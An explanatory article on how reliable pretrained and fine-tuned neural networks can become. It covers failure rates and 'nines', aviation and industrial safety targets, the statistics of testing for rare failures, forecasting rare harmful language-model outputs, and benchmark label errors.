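# Can pretrained and fine-tuned neural networks become almost perfectly reliable?

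## What near-perfect reliability means and how much of it different uses need

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Such networks now write text and software, read medical scans and drive cars. Most are right most of the time, which is enough for many uses, but some uses leave almost no room for error. For example, a driving system that caused only one death in every million miles would still be roughly a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver in the United States.

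Developers usually build a large neural network in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict missing or next parts of a very large, mostly unlabelled body of data. Given the words "the kettle is on the", a language model outputs a probability for every possible next word. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the word that actually followed, say "stove", more probable. It gives no extra weight to errors that could hurt somebody. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on examples, human ratings or automatic rewards to get the behaviour they want. A bank might fine-tune a pretrained language model on a few thousand answers its staff have written, so that the model answers a customer's letter instead of continuing it.

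### Failure rates, nines and the worst case

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. If the bank's model gives 20 wrong answers to 10,000 questions, its failure rate is 0.002 per answer. Engineers often express reliability in "nines". A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The number of nines is −log₁₀(failure rate), so the bank's model has about 2.7.

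A failure rate is an average, so it can hide particular cases in which a system always fails. Suppose a spam filter misfiles one message in a thousand, but misfiles every appointment letter from one hospital because of an odd attachment. Its average-case performance, on typical messages, is three nines, but its worst-case performance, on the messages it handles worst, is zero. That hospital's patients will care only about the worst case. Much of a good system's remaining failure comes from many kinds of situation that are each rare, usually called the tail.

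Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a related criticism of tests of AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A success rate doesn't show whether failures are predictable. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks and always fails the same 10%, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks, but not if it fails at random. A success rate also gives a formatting error the same weight as a deleted file. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score agents on consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and the severity of the harm when it breaks a rule. They leave the last score out of their overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still have a high average.

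### Why the unit matters

Deaths on American roads give a convenient rate to work with. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. The agency's projection for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99. The table rounds the rate to about one death per 100 million miles and converts it into other units, assuming 100 driving decisions per mile, an average speed of 30 miles per hour and 10,000 miles of driving a year. These are round assumptions, not measurements.

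| Unit | Failure rate | As a success rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99999999% | 10 |
| Per mile | 1 in 100 million | 99.999999% | 8 |
| Per hour | 1 in 3.3 million | 99.99997% | about 6.5 |
| Per year of driving | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 4 |

Every row describes the same deaths on the same roads, so someone could quote ten nines to make driving look superhuman or four to make it look easy. A number of nines is almost meaningless without a unit, and two systems can't be usefully compared until both use the same unit and count the same kind of failure.

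### What established engineering asks for

Aviation has the best-known target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies this limit separately to each catastrophic "failure condition", meaning each distinct way an aircraft's systems could cause multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Milder conditions have looser limits, about one per 10 million flight hours for a hazardous condition, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and about one per 100,000 for a major one, which may cause distress or injuries.

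The limit of one failure per billion flight hours began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, during work on Concorde, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours. The FAA adds that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. The limit for all systems together is only about three times stricter than the driving rate of one road death per 3.3 million hours, although this compares the loss of an aircraft with the death of one person.

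Under a second rule in the same guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This rule matters more for neural networks than the first. Designers meet the limit of one failure per billion hours by combining parts that are each far less reliable. In the FAA's example, a hidden fault is present one thousandth of the time and a second fault occurs once per million hours. If the two faults are independent, they coincide about once per billion hours. The FAA tells manufacturers to examine whether such faults are independent rather than assume it.

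Industrial plants use the safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A typical safety function shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, describes four levels, measured either by the probability that the function fails when needed or by the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. For functions needed at most once a year, a table from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts SIL 4, the strictest level, between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard sets SIL 4 between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion.

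Reliability figures are sometimes quoted without a unit. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, give the SIL 4 requirement as a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ without saying whether that is per demand or per hour. This is ten times stricter than the standard's limit if it means per demand, and a thousand times looser if it means per hour.

Four nines per demand is enough even for the strictest level because demands are rare. If pressure in the tank rises dangerously once in ten years and the valve fails once in 10,000 such events, the tank goes unprotected about once in 100,000 years. A moderately reliable safeguard on a moderately reliable process can therefore make accidents very rare.

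Both targets suit hardware, where parts wear out at rates that engineers can measure, but they are harder to apply to a neural network. Lundteigen separates wear-out failures from systematic faults, such as software mistakes, which reliability calculations cannot always include. A network's wrong answer to a particular input looks much more like a systematic fault, because nothing has worn out and the error has been there since training ended. The FAA likewise restricts its probabilities to hazards that are "statistically controllable". For complex functions that nobody can test exhaustively, it accepts disciplined development and verification as the way to limit design errors.

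AI agents have no comparable established standard, but one starting point is how much harm a single error can do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomously an agent acts, the more reliable it should have to be. Programmers who read an assistant's code before using it catch many of its mistakes, which is why coding assistants could become popular while still making plenty of errors. A 90% success rate that is acceptable in such an assistant may be unacceptable in an agent whose output takes effect without review.

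### Vance's argument

Alyssa Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) applies this sort of arithmetic to machine learning. Vance wanted to explain why neural networks had improved so fast at language and images while driverless cars kept missing their deadlines. Vance's answer is that researchers judge models by their average-case performance, but driverless cars have to match human worst-case performance.

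Vance's argument starts with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best models get about 99.9% of its test images right, and higher scores mean little because the test has only 10,000 images and a handful are ambiguous even to people. For human drivers, Vance calculates one fatal error in 10 billion decisions, based on one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile. (The essay prints this as a percentage with eleven nines, one too many, and the percentage for airline pilots has the same error.) The most reliable model Vance cites, a text generator from the safety group Redwood Research, reached about 99.997%, or three failures in 100,000. By these figures, human drivers are about 300,000 times more reliable. In Vance's view, driverless cars had a long way to go, since each further nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

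The figures for other jobs are similar. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients. If each operation has 200 points where a mistake could kill the patient, a machine surgeon would match that rate by making one fatal mistake per 60 million such points. McDonald's serves 70 million people a day. If the press runs one story a year about its staff racially abusing a customer, and reports a tenth of such cases, the rate is about one in 2.5 billion customers.

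Vance says all of these figures are rough estimates and expects the gap to remain under any reasonable change to them. The arithmetic seems to support this. If human drivers make one decision per mile instead of 100, they are still about 3,000 times more reliable than the text generator. The claim that each additional nine of reliability takes the same effort is weaker, because Vance gives no data for it.

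### What the objections change

A more serious problem is that the comparison counts any wrong label as a failure for a digit classifier, but counts a driver's mistake only when somebody dies. One commenter on the essay suggested that people are probably worse than neural networks at recognising images in under a second, and that drivers stay alive through caution, slowing down when they see something puzzling ahead. Another pointed out that drivers can easily correct most bad decisions with later ones, so they do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile.

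Deaths per mile equal errors per mile multiplied by the share of errors that end in a death. Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and gets one in a thousand wrong, which is no better than a digit classifier. The driver then makes one error every ten miles, or 10 million errors in 100 million miles. If only one of those errors causes a death, the driver matches the human safety record with three nines of reliability per decision. These numbers are invented but not absurd. Ten nines per decision would then describe the reliability of the driver combined with the time to react, the other road users, the brakes and the crash barrier.

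Recovery needs a warning and time to act, though. A driver has both when a car drifts towards the kerb, but a software agent can delete a database with a single command, without warning and before anyone can step in. Such errors have to be rare from the start, or something else has to stop the command.

Several commenters credited people's surroundings for their reliability. Engineers have spent a century making roads and vehicles more forgiving of mistakes, and surgery was far deadlier before better tools, procedures and training. The reply in the thread was that this hardly matters to a buyer, because if people are safe only within such arrangements and a machine cannot make use of them, people are still the safer choice. That is a good reply on the question of whom to employ, but it does not refute the point that human reliability depends on the surroundings.

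Another dispute was over whether a network could become more reliable by declining to answer when unsure. One commenter imagined that existing digit classifiers could reach six or seven nines if they said "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images. When challenged to say how, the commenter proposed calibrating the network's confidence and rejecting any answer with confidence below 90%. The challenger agreed that this would probably work for digits but doubted that it would work for harder tasks, and nobody in the exchange had tested it.

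Another objection is that the rate of one death per 100 million miles includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so an attentive driver does much better. A commenter answered that a fleet replacing all drivers need only beat the average, while a robotaxi replacing a sober taxi driver has to be safer than that. Together, the objections undermine most of the case for "ten nines" as a description of human judgement, but they don't change the number of deaths per mile. A driverless car still has to match that rate somehow, and humans evidently achieve it through caution, correction and forgiving roads as well as good decisions.

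### Why AI safety researchers care

Vance ends with a worry about AI in general, not just cars. Commercial pressure will push companies to improve their products' worst-case behaviour, which is welcome. But much of the risk from AI comes from a small number of very bad outcomes, and ordinary engineering might produce systems that appear safe, and almost always are, but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

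For example, suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, and one action in a billion does irreversible harm on a very large scale. If these failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the system has a 97% chance of getting through its first month without one, but also a 97% chance of at least one within ten years. A month without a failure would persuade most people that the system is safe, but it is almost no evidence of that. The later years could also be worse than the first month if there is any distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use.

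Road accidents are terrible, but they happen one at a time, so engineers can study each one and repair the system before the next. A sufficiently powerful system might do damage that leaves no chance for repair, so it has to be reliable from the start, and somebody has to know that it is before the first failure.

### The question

For a given use, unit and kind of failure, *q* is the highest acceptable failure rate, and *p* is the failure rate of the trained network when its outputs take effect directly. Developers can add safeguards, such as a second system that checks the output, a rule that forbids certain actions, a person who approves them, or a limit on where the system may operate. If these safeguards stop a share *c* of the network's failures, the whole system fails at a rate of *p*(1 − *c*), plus the rate of any new failures they introduce.

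Training alone reaches the target if pretraining and fine-tuning bring *p* down to *q*. Otherwise, the added measures must stop enough of the network's failures to reach *q*. If *p* is one in 10,000 and *q* is one in 100 million, they must stop 99.99% of those failures, including the ones that are hardest to notice.

Vance's examples from 2022 were of this second kind. The driverless cars of the time used several models inside a larger framework, not one network trained to do everything. Vance had also worked on AI for the McDonald's drive-through, where the developers did not let the language model generate text. Instead, people approved every spoken line beforehand. These examples show what cautious engineers chose to do with the networks they had, but not whether better training could have made the precautions unnecessary. That depends on how low *p* can go and whether anyone can measure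 it when it is that low.

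## How much testing it takes to show a very low failure rate

The most direct way to show that a system meets its target is to run it many times and count the failures. A good system will often have none, but that result is consistent with very different failure rates. A chatbot that has just given 1,000 acceptable answers might fail once in a billion answers or once in 2,000. Even at the worse rate, it would have a 61% chance of giving 1,000 acceptable answers in a row.

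### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5% for some value of *p*, a tester who has seen no failures can reject that value with 95% confidence. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After zero failures in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

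To show that a chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer less than once in a million answers, a developer therefore needs about 3 million answers without such an error. A computer can produce these quickly, but somebody has to judge them. At a minute each, that would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Testing whether an aircraft meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

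Under this rule, a system can meet the target and still fail the test. If its failure rate exactly equals the target, it has only a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its failure rate must be about one-thirteenth of the target.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate for 2013. That rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is close to today's. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016, though their successors at Waymo have since driven far more.

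The 275 million miles is a minimum because it allows for no deaths. By the same reasoning, a test that permits one death takes about 435 million miles, and a test that permits ten takes about 1.6 billion. The tester has to choose how many deaths to permit in advance, because extending the test after each death until the results look good enough will pass too many unsafe cars.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed for more ambitious aims, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

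| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Have an 80% chance of proving an improvement, if the cars really are 20% safer | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

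Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes so long because the percentage margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths counted. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so a 20% margin requires 96 deaths.

To prove that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a test must distinguish between two similar death rates. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 43. Such counts typically vary by six or seven by chance, so a test of that length would detect the improvement only half the time. If the cars are only 5% safer, a test needs 215 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. The human rate also changes while the test runs. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

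Under the same assumptions, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But a company with that many cars on public roads all day has more or less released its product already, and the public bears the risk of the test. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They recommend pilot schemes, other kinds of testing, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

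Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes less driving. We can use those rates to estimate the death rate only if the ratio of deaths to crashes is the same for the machine as for people. A car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still, on rare occasions, drive into a stationary lorry at full speed.

Developers also can't assume that a better score on something measurable means fewer of the failures that are too rare to measure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study of more than 500 image classifiers that recognised animal species, cancers and types of land use. Most changes to training improved only one measure of reliability. For example, adding edited copies of the training images helped the models with slightly unfamiliar pictures but did not clearly improve how well their stated confidence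 matched their accuracy.

### Earlier attempts with aircraft software

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure if they run a single copy, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once.

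They then asked whether testers could save time by removing bugs one at a time and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% after testers had removed one bug and 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach its target failure rate after testers had removed 23 bugs. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because testers find the frequent bugs first and the remaining ones cause failures less and less often. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data showing this tail of rare faults in large systems, where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

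These times are so long partly because a flight program handles ten inputs a second and Butler and Finelli assumed that testing runs no faster than flight. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years fall to 1.3 years. Language models are closer to this easier case, since developers can run many copies at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test set-up is right and whether the outputs are judged correctly. An automatic judge that misses a random tenth of bad answers only changes the rule of three from 3/*n* to 3.3/*n*, but if it always misses one kind of bad answer, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

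Another possible shortcut is to test the parts of a system separately and multiply their failure rates, as in the FAA's example of two faults, but this works only if the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined this for three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 3.3 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions are independent and underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would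 have if their failures were independent.

The same difficulty applies to safeguards around a neural network. Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 outputs and a checker has to stop 99.99% of those failures. By the rule of three, the developer would have to test the checker on about 30,000 real failures, with none missed, to show that it does. The network would have to generate about 300 million outputs to produce that many failures. Testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of one in 100 million also takes about 300 million outputs, so testing the checker separately doesn't reduce the number needed. It does so only if the developer can find or create failures faster than they occur naturally, and if these failures resemble the natural ones.

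### What other evidence can add

Nobody relies on test results alone, and Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much other evidence could help. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that changes with evidence. Suppose an observer begins with no idea how reliable a program is and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

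*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Establishing a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would take a billion hours of testing without failure, unless the observer had strong grounds for confidence before the test. An observer who wants to establish a 50% chance of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must in effect have believed before the test that the system was that reliable.

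A good track record could supply some of that confidence. If a developer's last *n* products all met such a target and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target, and the calculation assumes that it resembles the old ones. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may be wrong about the world. For a driving network, it isn't clear that anyone could write an adequate description. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all of this evidence supports somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of one failure in a billion hours.

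They preferred to design systems that do not need such software. British nuclear guidance at the time, for example, did not let designers assume fewer than one software failure per 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held, but they denied having set a fixed numerical limit. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

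### When the count misleads

All of these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the RAND study makes this assumption, and he thought its conclusion was right on that basis. Derek Jones (2025) quotes his message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. The assumption is often false for neural networks.

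Distribution shift can make even a very large test misleading. Suppose 1% of the questions people ask a chatbot are of a kind that the test left out, and the model fails on one in a thousand of these. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000. The developer could collect 3 million test answers without a failure, claim a rate below one in a million, and be wrong by at least a factor of ten. Running the same test for longer would not help, because it would still leave out those questions.

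The trials may also depend on one another. A developer can get 3 million answers by asking 3,000 questions a thousand times each. But if the model always fails on certain questions, the test has effectively sampled only 3,000 questions. With no failures, the developer can conclude only that such questions make up at most about one in a thousand. Likewise, a fleet that drives the same sunny streets every day adds many miles but little evidence about how it handles snow.

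Strictly, each new version of a network is a new system, so the count of failure-free tests restarts at zero. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad bug fix can reduce reliability, and that only a long run without failures afterwards can show that it hasn't. In some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to do harm as good. Engineers can limit the problem by keeping the parts of a system separate, so that changing one part doesn't invalidate the evidence about the others. Fine-tuning a network doesn't allow this, because it can change parameters that affect all of the network's behaviour. The old version's test record is still some evidence about the new one, but how much is a matter of judgement.

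### Making rare events common

Simulation removes the danger of a road test and much of the delay, but simulating ordinary driving is nearly as wasteful as real driving because almost nothing goes wrong. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes two standard remedies, importance sampling and splitting.

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in a million, and the car hits the child in 1% of these cases. Ordinary simulation would produce about one crash per 100 million trips. A tester can instead make a child run out on every second trip and expect about 100 crashes in 20,000 trips. Children now run out 500,000 times as often as they really do, so the tester divides the observed crash rate of 1 in 200 by 500,000 to get the true rate of 1 in 100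 million.

The correction depends on knowing how often children really run into the road. If testers assume it happens on one trip in a million and the true figure is one in 100,000, their estimate is ten times too low. The simulated child also has to move like a real one and look like one to the car's sensors, and the estimate leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to include. Liu and Feng add that the method can become exponentially less precise as the number of variables grows. When a tester changes the weather, the light and the behaviour of twenty other road users at once, the correction factors are multiplied together, and a few runs with very large weights can determine the result. Most tests of this kind have therefore covered only simple scenes.

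Splitting divides the path to a failure into stages. Suppose a simulated car comes within two seconds of a collision on one trip in 1,000, gets within half a second in 1% of those cases, and crashes in 1% of those. Multiplying these rates gives one crash in 10 million trips. The tester copies each run that reaches a stage and continues the copies separately, so each stage needs at most a few thousand runs. This works only if failures develop through such stages. A car gets closer to an obstacle before hitting it, but a classifier may go from right to wrong on an odd image without any near miss to detect.

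### Forecasting from the worst outputs

Testers can often detect near misses in a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every possible output, including those it does not produce in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict failures too rare for a test to catch.

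A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. A tester can estimate this by asking the same question many times. For one exact wording of the answer, the tester can calculate it directly from the model's own probabilities. Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities and a few have much larger ones, so the tester measures how the highest values rise as the number of queries grows, then extends the trend to larger numbers of queries.

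Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume, on the basis of the statistics of extreme values, that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. They fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test. To see how it works, suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, −log *Q* has fallen from 6 to 4, which is a third. Each further tenfold increase in queries cuts it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst query in 100,000 should produce a harmful answer about one time in 60. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

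The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each, and Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. But the average error was about 50-fold, so some predictions were very poor. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten, had an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

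The method was better at predicting how common highly risky queries would be, though it was typically off by a factor of six or seven. Jones and colleagues also predicted the chance of at least one harmful answer across a deployment. This chance can be high even when the risk from each query is low. For example, 100,000 queries that each carry a risk of one in 100,000 have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this overall chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

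Most of these experiments tracked one fixed wording of the harmful answer. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast whether the worst query would get a harmful answer more than half the time in 75% of cases.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten or more would be unacceptable for certifying an aircraft, but it may be good enough to warn a developer that a model with no failures in testing is likely to fail within its first 100,000 queries. The forecast assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, but attackers change their questions when the old ones fail. It also assumes that the rarest failures follow the same trend as slightly less rare ones. That assumption would fail for a spam filter that is nearly perfect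 except on messages from one hospital, if the test contained no such messages.

The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while real services handle billions of queries a day. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion means extending the curve a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to hold at that scale but did not check, because they would have had to generate millions or billions of queries. They also suggest applying the method to models already in use, where researchers could keep correcting the forecast with new queries.

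## How often current language models fail in tests

Researchers usually test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers, and count any answer that disagrees with the reference as a failure. But some reference answers are wrong, and some questions have no single right answer. These flaws hardly matter when a model gets half the questions wrong, but when it gets 95% right, they may account for most of the other 5%. Nobody can then tell from the score how often the model really fails.

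### Label errors

According to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), scores on a benchmark usually start below 50%, climb to 90 or 95% and level off. Researchers then blame the remaining errors on bad questions and move to a harder benchmark, so developers have little reason to find out whether their models are reliable on the easier one.

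Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from fifteen benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, tables, reading, common sense and images. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible.

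They removed 26 of the 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and corrected one. One of the removed problems starts with ten cattle stalls, then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls". They also removed 27 of the 300 questions sampled from SVAMP, a simpler set, and corrected three. The true number of bad questions in each sample may be higher, because questions were inspected only if at least one model's answer differed from the reference answer.

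The share of apparent errors caused by bad questions varies widely between benchmarks, so bad questions can't be assumed to explain a model's last few errors on every benchmark. Cleaning SVAMP cut the average model's errors from 18.8 to 4.3, which means about three quarters of the apparent errors came from bad questions. The share was about half on GSM8K, but only 5% on a set of high-school mathematics questions and 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

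Some of the real failures were on very easy questions. In one, somebody who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it" gets full of ink. Most models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. Other failures followed patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models had no such trouble. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number. It calculated that 4,422 pupils fill 737 six-seat buses, then answered 738 on the grounds that nobody can hire a fraction of a bus. On similar problems with a prime number as the answer, it made this mistake 20% of the time. A model with such a weakness can still get an excellent average score if the benchmark contains few questions of that kind.

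These models are from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much more capable. The best of them, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, made no errors on ten of the fourteen text benchmarks. Over all fourteen, it made 13 errors in 2,752 questions, or about one in 200. Even a perfect score would not have proved very much, partly because cleaning a benchmark to remove false failures also makes it smaller. By the rule of three, no errors on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 90. No errors on all 2,752 questions would lower that limit to about one in 900, which is roughly three nines per answer.

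### Marking physics answers again

Label errors are harder to find in advanced subjects, where few people can check the answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physics professors and graduate researchers to audit questions from their own subfields in six benchmarks. Frontier models had done poorly on several of these benchmarks, which did not match the experience of physicists who used the models.

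The physicists examined 308 apparent errors. In 194 of them (63%), the question or the reference answer was defective. In another 95, the model was right but the automatic grader marked it wrong. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal. The other 19 (6%) were the model's own mistakes.

Ansari and colleagues then corrected the marking, repaired or removed the bad questions, and tested the models again. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch. The first two columns of scores are averages over repeated attempts at each question.

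| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions with at least one right answer in four attempts, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

The original and corrected scores do not cover the same set of questions. HLE-Physics, for example, shrank from 202 questions to 116. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every time, so a wrong answer that matched a wrong reference still counts as right. Bad questions cannot explain most of the change on CritPt, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions under the team's marking before anyone repaired a question.

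Ansari and colleagues describe these benchmarks as nearly saturated. That fairly describes the model's ability, since many of the problems would challenge a professional physicist. But 87% is less than one nine (90%) of reliability, and means the model fails about one attempt in eight. The small share of genuine mistakes in the audit doesn't contradict this, because the audit started from apparent errors and left out most of the questions that the model got right.

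GPT-5.6 Sol still failed at least three times out of four on 45 of the corrected questions. In one, all four attempts correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves. In another, all four used a wavelength that the question excluded. These are correlated errors, meaning that several runs make the same mistake on the same input. Asking the model again or taking its most common answer does not remove them.

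### The zero-error horizon

A score also depends on which questions the tester includes. A model might multiply small numbers perfectly and large ones badly, so the tester can raise or lower its accuracy by choosing the range. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes reporting the range over which a model makes no errors at all. Fix a model, a type of problem and the exact wording of the prompt. If *C* is the set of problems the model solves and *T*ₙ is the set of all problems of size *n* or smaller, then

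zero-error horizon = the largest *n* for which every problem in *T*ₙ is in *C*

The tester tries every problem of the smallest size, then every problem of the next size, and stops at the first size where the model makes a mistake. The model always gives its most probable answer, so the definition involves no randomness. Sato's results for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in late 2025, were as follows.

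| Task | Measure of size | Zero-error horizon | A failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two whole numbers | The larger number | 126 | 127 × 82: answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 |
| Say whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s | Length of the string | 4 | 11000: answered odd |
| Say whether a string of brackets is balanced | Length of the string | 10 | A string of 11 brackets: answered balanced |
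| Find the fewest colours a graph needs if joined points must differ | Number of points | 4 | A five-point graph that needs two colours: answered three |

The bracket error is especially surprising because a string with an odd number of brackets cannot be balanced. According to Sato, the same model could write complex software for simulating fluids.

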